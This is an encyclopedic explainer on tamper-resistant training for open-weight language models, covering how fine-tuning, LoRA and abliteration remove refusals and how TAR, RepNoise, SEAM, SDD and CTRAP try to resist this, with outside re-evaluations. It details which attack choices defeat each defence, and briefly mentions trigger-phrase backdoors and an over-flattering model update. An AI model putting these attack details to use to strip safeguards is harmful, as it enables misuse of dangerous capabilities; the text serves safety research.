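# Tamper-resistant training and the release of open-weight AI models

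## What control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights

Tamper-resistant training is a group of methods for building an AI model whose safeguards survive other people's attempts to retrain it. A safeguard here means anything built into a model to prevent harmful use, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. These methods matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and change. A company that keeps a model on its own servers decides who may alter it, but it permanently loses that control once it publishes the weights. Any remaining protection has to be built into the weights themselves.

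*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives several reasons for developers to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations can run it on premises that sensitive data must not leave, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to their own use. But open models have also become powerful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts them only several months behind the best closed models, whose developers warn that their own systems may be crossing dangerous capability thresholds.

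### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a program combines with the user's text to produce an answer. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion of them and fills about 350 gigabytes. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of words, and the model picks up most of its knowledge. The developer then trains it more briefly, on much smaller sets of examples, to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, which changes the same numbers that store its knowledge.

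Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It starts from the existing weights, θ, and searches for a change, Δθ, that makes the answers in the new data more probable. This works for any answers, so someone else can use fine-tuning to remove refusals that a developer added the same way.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store working figures for each weight as well as the weight itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. For each large table of weights it adapts, W₀, the method learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀, and the adapted model uses W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, W₀ can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million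 numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows (a "rank" of four), they hold about 98,000 numbers between them. Over the whole model, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and each new version took up 35 megabytes of storage instead of 350 gigabytes.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, the kind people normally use to change a model's behaviour. It did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity and, in some settings, when the model trained on large batches of examples at a time. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more hardware than running it. For open weights, this lower hardware requirement matters even more than LoRA's performance, because anyone who can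 run an open model can, more or less, retrain it.

### Infrastructure controls before and after release

A developer that keeps a model's weights in-house can use infrastructure controls (access limits, signatures, logs and monitoring) to decide who may retrain or run the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls around the weights. Two people must authorise access, and only approved software may run on company machines. Anthropic also limits outgoing traffic, and because the weights are so large, an attempt to transfer them out should be noticed.

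Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are more concerned with secret changes to a model's weights than with theft. They recommend that a company keep a hash of the approved weights, a short fingerprint that changes when any of the numbers change, and periodically check it against the model serving customers. Several people should approve each new version, and a log should record who approved it and what tests it went through first. They concede that many such measures slow work down, which keeps companies from adopting them.

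Other controls sit between the model and its users. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller models that screen inputs and outputs, to block a narrow class of material on weapons of mass destruction. A provider can also check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds both weight security and deployment measures in the policies of twelve developers.

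Publishing the weights removes these controls. Two-person authorisation and traffic limits no longer protect the file, because it is on a public site. The developer has no logs of what happens after the download, so, as Tse and colleagues point out, it cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Customer checks no longer apply, because people can run the model without dealing with the developer. A developer can release a content filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external tools trivial for a user to disable.

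The developer also loses the ability to fix a flawed model for everyone who uses it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can remove an open model from its own page and post a better one, but existing copies keep working, and the fix reaches only users who install it.

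Cryptographic signatures still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but they can't prevent anyone from altering the weights. Google (2025), working with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released a tool for signing models so that users can verify that their copy is exactly the one the developer made. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) likewise recommends that producers attach signed, tamper-proof claims to their models. Signing protects users against a stranger who has put a poisoned copy on a download site. Altered weights fail the check, but a user who wants them can skip it and run the model anyway.

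Anyone who downloads open weights effectively has the same access as a thief who got past all of Anthropic's hundred-odd controls. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the very largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A developer can't take weights back once it has published them, but it can delay the loss of control by first offering the model through its own servers and watching how people use it before deciding whether to publish.

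### Knowledge, refusals and values

Protection built into the weights could try to preserve three different things: gaps in a model's knowledge, its refusals, or its wider values.

A developer can create gaps in a model's knowledge by removing material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from the published experiments that filtering out entire domains of science or engineering can make safeguards more durable, but that filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not.

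A model trained to refuse a request still has the knowledge to answer it, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. Fine-tuning can do this. So can abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that triggers refusal, without further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) criticises two well-known defences for assuming that an attacker must fine-tune, which overlooks abliteration.

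Values are a broader category, covering what training has disposed a model to refuse, prefer and pursue. Banerjee and Aarne describe changes that a saboteur might secretly train into a model, such as a steady political slant, bad behaviour set off by a trigger phrase, or a secret loyalty that the model would pursue across many situations. They think current models lack the ability for the last of these. Someone with open weights can attempt the same changes without hiding them. A test that only counts refused requests could miss such a change completely, because a model may still decline to discuss weapons while slanting everything it writes about politics.

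Refusals have the longest record of failure, going back to 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it would follow nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 also lost its safeguards after fine-tuning on 100 or fewer examples, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions. In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had used one graphics processor and less than $200 to reduce the largest Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate to about 1% of harmful requests, while preserving its general abilities.

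Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service, without access to its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from this that the real weakness is fine-tuning itself, which restricting the distribution of weights doesn't address. The argument has some force, because screening customers' data is an imperfect defense. Qi and colleagues also broke the model's refusals with ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic. Still, a company that sells fine-tuning runs the resulting model on its own machines and can switch it off when it discovers abuse, but it can't switch off models that others run from published weights.

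### What counts as a successful attack

Safeguards are easy to remove if the attacker is willing to ruin the model. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if the model complies more with unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, and they allow a loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that limit, some attacks produced models that scored as harmful but may have been too damaged to give anyone practical help.

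A defence can try to keep the safeguard in place, or it can try to make the model's abilities collapse if the safeguard is removed. It must also leave the model useful, and many defences don't. Casper and colleagues find that techniques able to withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to substantially reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Long enough training will probably undo any safeguard, so researchers often compare defences by recovery time, the number of training steps an attacker needs to restore a blocked behaviour to a set level. Each step adjusts the weights once, usually based on a small batch of examples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) expresses this view mathematically by treating defences as ways of slowing the attacker's training.

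Published recovery times may overstate how long a defence lasts. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers run the attacks, the best defences trained into a finished model last several hundred steps. Part of that gap arises because the first figure counts examples and the second counts steps, and one step can use many examples. The rest seems to come from who chose the attack. A defence that holds under one set of training choices can fail under another, and its inventors may not have tried the one that breaks it.

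The number of training steps is also an imperfect measure of the effort an attack takes. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be the harder part, though they consider this unsettled.

### One defence, any number of attacks

Attackers have an advantage because they act after the developer. The developer chooses its defence before release and cannot revise it in the copies already out. Attackers can then read the paper that explains the defence, experiment on a private copy for as long as their money lasts, and wait for cheaper chips or a better method. Even if most of them fail, anyone who succeeds can post the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make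 harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

How difficult it must be to remove safeguards depends on the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove them, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. A few extra days of work would deter those actors least. Unskilled users may not need to do the work themselves, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards.

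Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two common and harmless collections of instructions, and found that the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than under deliberate attack. They offer two possible explanations: new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one reduces the other. They worry that customers won't notice the change. For example, a firm might fine-tune a well-behaved model to tutor high-school students and still trust the safeguards that this training has weakened.

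This makes the defender's task easier. The firm wants the safeguards to last and will not look for a way around them, so a defence too weak to stop a determined attacker could still be useful here. However, it would have to let the model learn from harmless training data, or nobody would build on the model.

### Two ways to respond

One response is to build resistance to tampering into the weights and keep improving it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open models to embed safeguards in the model itself, though it acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. These safeguards can be worthwhile without being unbreakable, because each extra hour or dollar an attack requires should deter some attackers, and the public keeps the benefits of an open model. Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest training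 against a wider variety, for longer, or from pretraining onward.

The other response is to assume that a released model has no safeguards and to decide on that basis whether to release it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the resistance techniques then available. Lermen and colleagues had argued in 2023 that anyone planning to publish weights should assess what fine-tuning could do to them. Tse and colleagues want developers to set the capability levels that trigger concern lower for open models than for closed ones, because no later control will reduce the risk. On this view, a developer assesses what the model can do without safeguards and its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This approach leaves some useful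 models unpublished, and it depends on testers who can match the abilities of future attackers.

A cautious developer can train the weights to resist tampering and still decide whether to publish them on the assumption that the resistance will fail. The two responses conflict only when a model would be too dangerous to publish without its safeguards and the developer proposes to publish it anyway because of its tamper resistance.

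## TAR: training a model against simulated attacks

In Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, the developer attacks a copy of the model, measures what the attack recovered, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. After several hundred rounds, the developer publishes the weights. Several outside groups have attacked TAR since it appeared in 2024, so the evidence on how well it resists tampering no longer comes only from the original paper.

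### Self-destructing models

The approach goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), who wanted a published model to stay useful for its intended tasks while giving an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They defined the head start as

E(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, D)) − max_f M(f(θᵣ, D))

Here θ is the published weights, θᵣ is a set of untrained random weights, D is a fixed set of examples of the harmful task, f is a fine-tuning procedure and M is the resulting score. Each maximum is taken over all the procedures the attacker has the resources to try, so the formula compares the best result from the published model with the best result from scratch. If E is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model.

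Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop stands in for the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights to lower the quantity

(error on the wanted task) − (average error of the attacked copies on the harmful task)

Because of the minus sign, lowering the total raises the attacker's error. Meta-learning is usually used to search for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but MLAC uses it to search for weights from which the model learns one task slowly.

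Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They had to replace every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. Their attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and keep the best. Even so, the attacker did about as well starting from the MLAC model as from random weights, whatever the amount of data. An older technique, which strips information from a model without simulating any fine-tuning, made no difference.

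In the BERT-tiny experiment, simulating 16 attack steps was enough to hold off attackers who trained for up to 1,000. TAR depends on short simulations also protecting large models against longer attacks, because simulating long attacks on these models thousands of times would take too much compute. But the BERT-tiny experiment was only a first trial, with a single harmful task that the defender knew in advance. Henderson and colleagues left stronger attackers for later work, including ones that train adapters instead of the whole model.

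### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion parameters. The 2025 version, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the same method but makes a weaker claim for it.

TAR has two stages. In the first, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. To block dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model so that hazardous text produced random-looking activity inside it, while continuing to train it on harmless text. This safeguard by itself was weak against fine-tuning attacks. On a biology test where guessing scores 25%, the model scored 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% on average after them.

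The second stage makes the safeguard last. It searches for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

In the first term, attack(θ) is the set of weights that an attacker would end up with after fine-tuning θ. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is high when those attacked weights handle the hazardous text in D_TR well, and E averages it over a chosen set of simulated attackers. The second term, the retain loss, protects ordinary ability. It has two parts:

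L_retain = (error in predicting harmless text) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The squared difference is between h_θ(x), the model's internal activity on a harmless text x, and its activity on the same text before the second stage began. The two λs are fixed numbers that set how much each goal counts.

For the tamper-resistance loss, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried MLAC's approach of maximizing the attacker's error, but it worked badly in a large model. The error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and was low again by the later ones, so an attacker could succeed by continuing the attack. They chose to maximize entropy instead, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. At maximum entropy, the attacked model treats every word in its vocabulary as equally likely. After enough training, the attacked model's entropy stayed near that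 maximum throughout the simulated attack.

In each iteration for biology, the program picks one of six simulated attackers, which combine three choices of training text with two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step). It fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as that attacker would. At intervals, it tests the attacked weights on hazardous text that the attack did not use and calculates which small change to those weights would raise the entropy.

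In principle, the program should then trace how each original weight influenced the outcome through all 64 steps, but that would take far too much computing. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and uses the change calculated for the attacked weights on the original ones. It combines this with the change calculated from the retain loss, counting the tamper-resistance term four times as much, then updates the original model once and discards the attacked weights. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times on eight data-centre graphics processors.

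### The authors' own tests

The TAR researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but don't ask for anything directly hazardous. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a 57-subject test, leaving out the subjects related to the blocked field. In the 2024 version, they ran up to 28 fine-tuning attacks to try to restore the blocked knowledge. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000.

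| 2024 results (% correct) | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazard questions, TAR before attack | 24.0 | 29.2 | 26.3 |
| Hazard questions, TAR after attack (average) | 31.3 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Hazard questions, best of four other methods after attack | 57.2 | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
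| General knowledge, TAR | 54.9 | 57.9 | 55.8 |

Biology is the most informative column because the original model scored well above chance there. The other methods lost most of their effect under attack, while the TAR model's score stayed within about six points of chance. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10 to 12 points.

A developer can accept less tamper resistance to preserve more of a model's general knowledge. In the 2025 tests, Tamirisa and colleagues cut the weight on tamper resistance from four to one. The general knowledge score rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, but the average biology score after attack also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

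They also tested whether honest users could still adapt the model. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two. But when TAR blocks an attack, the model's ordinary abilities collapse. A biology company could therefore ruin its own model if its data happened to include some of the blocked material.

TAR did much less for refusals. Here the loss is lower when the attacked model still favors a refusal over a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama. Before those attacks, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against ordinary Llama, so TAR had made the model easier to misuse before anyone attacked it with fine-tuning. TAR also lowered the model's score on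 a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

The abstract of the 2024 version claimed that attackers could not remove TAR safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". But the paper also reported that TAR was not robust to the two attacks that used LoRA, an adapter method that most people with limited hardware would choose because it needs fewer computing resources.

### What changed when others ran the attacks

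Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Google re-evaluated the biology version of TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models that the inventors had released and attacked them only by fine-tuning, the kind of attack that the inventors claimed both defences could resist.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original TAR attacks almost unchanged, running each five times with different random seeds. A random seed is a number that determines the order in which fine-tuning software shuffles the training examples. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, so the original results were not wrong. But for each attack, the most successful of the five runs brought the model's score on hazardous biology knowledge back above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The TAR paper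 had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, at about 45%.

Next they replaced the custom training code with a standard, widely used program, and the attacks became more reliable. In the runs where TAR resisted the attack, the first few updates to the weights were enormous, and the attacker's error jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. If so, an attacker only needs to keep the early steps small, which is a common precaution in training. When they changed the learning rate schedule to do this, the error fell smoothly and the attack largely recovered the knowledge every time.

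Two other tests suggest that the knowledge had never left the model. In the first, which involved no fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in Llama's usual chat format and had either GPT-4o or people extract the answers from its free-form replies. The first TAR model they tested scored above 45%, although it had scored at chance in the standard format. In the second test, they fine-tuned a newer TAR model only on text from the retain set, the material that TAR is supposed to leave alone. Hazardous knowledge largely returned, though nothing in that text should have taught it. The first section distinguished missing knowledge from trained refusals. TAR is meant to remove knowledge, but its effect is closer to that of a trained refusal.

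RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024) by Domenic Rosati and others, did no better. It pushes a model's internal representation of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that a defended Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues varied the random seed and found that, at two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Switching to standard training code broke the defence more consistently. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples did too, restoring much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so it is hard to know how well the defence would have worked on new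 questions.

An appendix to *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, describes an attack that defeats the method and lists RepNoise's sensitivity to settings as a limitation. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. The paper's main results used a single seed.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR paper summarised its tests. Of the 28 attacks on the biology model, 20 used the same data and varied only details such as the learning rate or the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Only two used LoRA, which worked and was the most effective attack, so it had little influence on the average even though a real attacker would choose it.

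### Why "thousands" became "hundreds"

In an appendix to the 2025 version, Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem with seeds to the software that distributed training data among several processors. It had replaced the random seeds they chose with a default, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used during training.

With the fault corrected, they found the same variability as Qi and colleagues at 1,000 steps. But the attacker's error stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five repeats. They shortened the standard attack to 500 steps, averaged each result over three seeds and changed "thousands" in the abstract to "hundreds".

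They had also found hazardous material in the retain set, which was supposed to contain only harmless text. The retain loss had therefore preserved some of what the rest of the training was meant to block, and they blamed this for the weakness to chat formatting. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the formatting trick no longer worked on the new biology model, but found that the model now responded to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous. The model also did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

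The reply does not address the gentler learning-rate schedule or the recovery from harmless text. Qi and colleagues ran those attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results do not directly refute a claim about 500. But the new 500-step results also include several failures. The average score after attack was 35.2% in biology (26 attacks), 27.1% in chemistry (24) and 28.6% in cybersecurity (24). In biology, 18 of the attacks left the score at 30% or below, which is hardly better than guessing, while the other eight raised it above 40%. Four of those eight, the two LoRA attacks and two that used a learning rate far below any in TAR's training, raised it to between 60% and 68%. The other four used an unfamiliar optimiser or a learning rate that rose and fell in cycles.

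All six simulated attackers in biology had updated every weight, with the same optimiser and a steady learning rate. Every attack that took the model above 40% departed from that pattern. Many other attacks that departed from it failed, including one that used a new set of hazardous texts, so TAR had trained the model to resist more than those six attacks. But it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted which departures would work.

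### Attackers outside the training set

*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a graduate thesis at MIT, found the same dependence on chance. Zhang attacked TAR with both full fine-tuning and methods that use less compute by training only part of the model. TAR resisted better than a model without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some random starts and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

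Suppose an attack works one time in five. An attacker who runs it five times, with a new seed each time, has about a two-in-three chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and after ten runs the chance is almost 90%. The attacker can test each result and keep the best, so a defender who reports the average of those runs understates what the attacker can achieve.

In a February 2026 study of slowed training, Rosati and colleagues gave TAR a harder test. They fine-tuned a TAR-defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology at five learning rates and counted the steps until its WMDP accuracy passed 0.60. Before fine-tuning, the defended model's accuracy was 0.290, compared with 0.482 for the undefended model.

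| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | TAR: steps (final accuracy) | No defence: steps (final accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 (0.307) | 93 (0.607) |
| 5 | 126 (0.609) | 30 (0.651) |
| 8 | 76 (0.620) | 20 (0.618) |
| 10 | 66 (0.638) | 20 (0.629) |
| 30 | 66 (0.618) | 10 (0.609) |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model had relearned almost nothing after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed the threshold after only 93. Someone who ran only that test could conclude that TAR resists hundreds of steps, but at the other four rates the defence lasted between 66 and 126 steps. That is three to seven times as long as the undefended model lasted, though part of the difference comes from TAR's lower starting score. The delay is tiny in practice, since even thousands of steps may cost an attacker little.

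The highest of these rates lies between the two that Tamirisa and colleagues used for their simulated attackers, so an unfamiliar learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Rosati and colleagues used a newer base model and their own training set-up, and either could have made the difference. If Qi and colleagues are right that TAR depends on unstable early steps, its strength would vary with details like these.

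TAR minimises an average loss over a finite set of simulated attackers, which helps to explain these results. A low average doesn't guarantee that the model will resist an attacker outside the set, or even the worst one inside it. The knowledge is still in the weights. Training has only made it hard for the simulated attackers to recover, and there are many other ways to attack the model.

The best argument for continuing is that the defender can add more simulated attackers. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous training, which left it with an average hazardous biology score of 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attacker to the simulated set, and the score fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the benefit extended beyond the type of attack they had added. The model also resisted attacks for longer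 as they raised the length of the simulations from 8 steps to 64.

But each added attacker or step makes training more expensive, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the cost of scaling to larger models as a limitation. The patch was also made before release, and nobody can patch copies already downloaded. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and present it as a supplement to other measures. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) has since extended this kind of scrutiny to six defences.

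Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe rated "TL-15" can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable label for TAR would have to specify the base model, the type of fine-tuning, the optimiser, the range of learning rates and the number of steps. It would also have to exclude LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that an attacker could be expected to use.

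## Self-destructing models and the tests of many defences at once

TAR is meant to stop harmful training from working. A second strategy lets the training remove the model's refusals but makes it also destroy the model's ability to write a sensible answer. Henderson and colleagues' original self-destructing model lost only a single blocked task, but the newer versions put everything the model can do at risk.

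### How SEAM sets the trap

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built a defence called SEAM around the gradients that an attacker's training would follow. A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the model's error would rise if that weight increased. Training lowers the error by moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. SEAM compares two gradients: g_h, calculated on harmful questions and answers, and g_b, calculated on ordinary, benign instructions. Its central loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

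L_sd(θ) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so lowering this loss pushes the gradients towards opposite directions.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a model has only two weights and that, before the defence, its harmful gradient is (1, 0) and its benign gradient is (0, 1). An attacker takes a step of 0.1 against the harmful gradient, which changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). For a small step, the error on a task changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The harmful error therefore falls by 0.1 and the benign error doesn't change. Now suppose SEAM has turned the benign gradient to (−0.8, 0.6), so that its cosine with the harmful gradient is −0.8. The same step still lowers the harmful error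 by 0.1, but now raises the benign error by 0.08.

This arithmetic holds only near the released weights, because SEAM fixes the angle between the two gradients only there, and both change as the weights move. The loss does not prevent the harmful gradient from turning, after many steps, to (0.6, 0.8) while the benign one is still (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product would then be zero, and the next small step towards harm would no longer degrade benign performance.

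Unless the gradients are exactly opposed, the defence also has a gap at the starting point, where some steps lower both errors. In the example, a step of (−0.02, −0.06) lowers each error by 0.02. An attacker who trains on harmful and harmless material together is in effect looking for steps like that.

SEAM's full loss has two more parts:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α L_up(θ) + β L_sd(θ)

The unlearning loss, L_ul, raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The utility loss, L_up, trains the model to refuse harmful questions, and α and β set the balance between the losses. When Wang and colleagues left out L_sd, attacks barely affected the model's general ability, so the collapse comes from the opposed gradients. Without L_up, the model performed close to chance even before any attack.

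Training on the cosine is awkward because it requires knowing how each gradient changes as each weight moves. For a model with seven billion weights, that is a table of 49 quintillion numbers. Wang and colleagues avoid building the table, H, because they only need its product with one direction, δ. They estimate this by nudging the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction and recalculating the gradient:

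Hδ ≈ [g(θ + εδ) − g(θ)] / ε

If ε is too large, the estimate is wrong, and if it is too small, rounding errors overwhelm the estimate. In the paper's tests, values that were too large or too small either damaged the model before release or weakened the trap.

### What SEAM withstood

Wang and colleagues used 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples to defend a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 other harmful examples at five learning rates. They measured harmfulness with a classifier and ability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests. SEAM had lowered that average by less than one point before the attacks. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

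| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | No defence: harmfulness / ability (%) | SEAM: harmfulness / ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 / 51.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 / 50.6 | 3.1 / 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 / 50.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The SEAM model stayed mostly intact and kept refusing under weak attacks, but strong attacks reduced its answers to strings of punctuation and short words. Wang and colleagues also tested obvious ways to avoid this collapse. When they mixed harmful examples into harmless ones, the undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6% at the highest proportion, compared with 9.5% for the SEAM model, which kept its ability. Much longer training at low learning rates also made the model collapse, which is some evidence that the gradients stay opposed further from the starting point than the loss guarantees.

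In the SEAM tests, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. No attack in the main comparison compromised the model, but attacks in three further tests did. One used kinds of harmful request that SEAM had not trained on, and left the model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability. The other two were on newer Llama models, which reached 12.6% and 17.5% harmfulness. All three scores are far below those of undefended models, which reached between 27% and 78% under the same attacks. But they suggest that an attack can be strong enough to overcome refusal without making the model collapse, and an attacker is free to search for that strength.

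A model's collapse also sets an attacker back less than it might seem. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 examples, its ability stayed at about half the original level. But an attacker does not need to repair the model, because the next attempt can start from a fresh copy of the published file.

The trap also works only if the attacker trains the model, and some attacks need no training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kevin Kuo and colleagues showed that such attacks get past SEAM and, to a lesser extent, TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same for a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

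### SDD and CTRAP

Two other defences aim for the same collapse in different ways. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. In one example, a request for help with bullying a child gets a sentence about J.K. Rowling. They randomly matched about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, and replaced any answer too close in meaning to the request.

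The idea is that harmful fine-tuning makes the harmful answer more likely and the model's existing answer less likely. If the existing answer is good general writing, making it less likely should damage the model's ability to write well in general. Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem about a much simplified model, but the theorem proves only that such damage can happen under some conditions. The damage did occur in their experiments. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 80% of an ordinary Llama 2 chat model's answers received the worst harm rating, compared with none of the SDD model's. The SDD model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell from 47.0% to 29.3%.

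Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, simulate the attacker, as TAR does, but for one step only, and they want the opposite result. Their loss is

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α∇L_h(θ))

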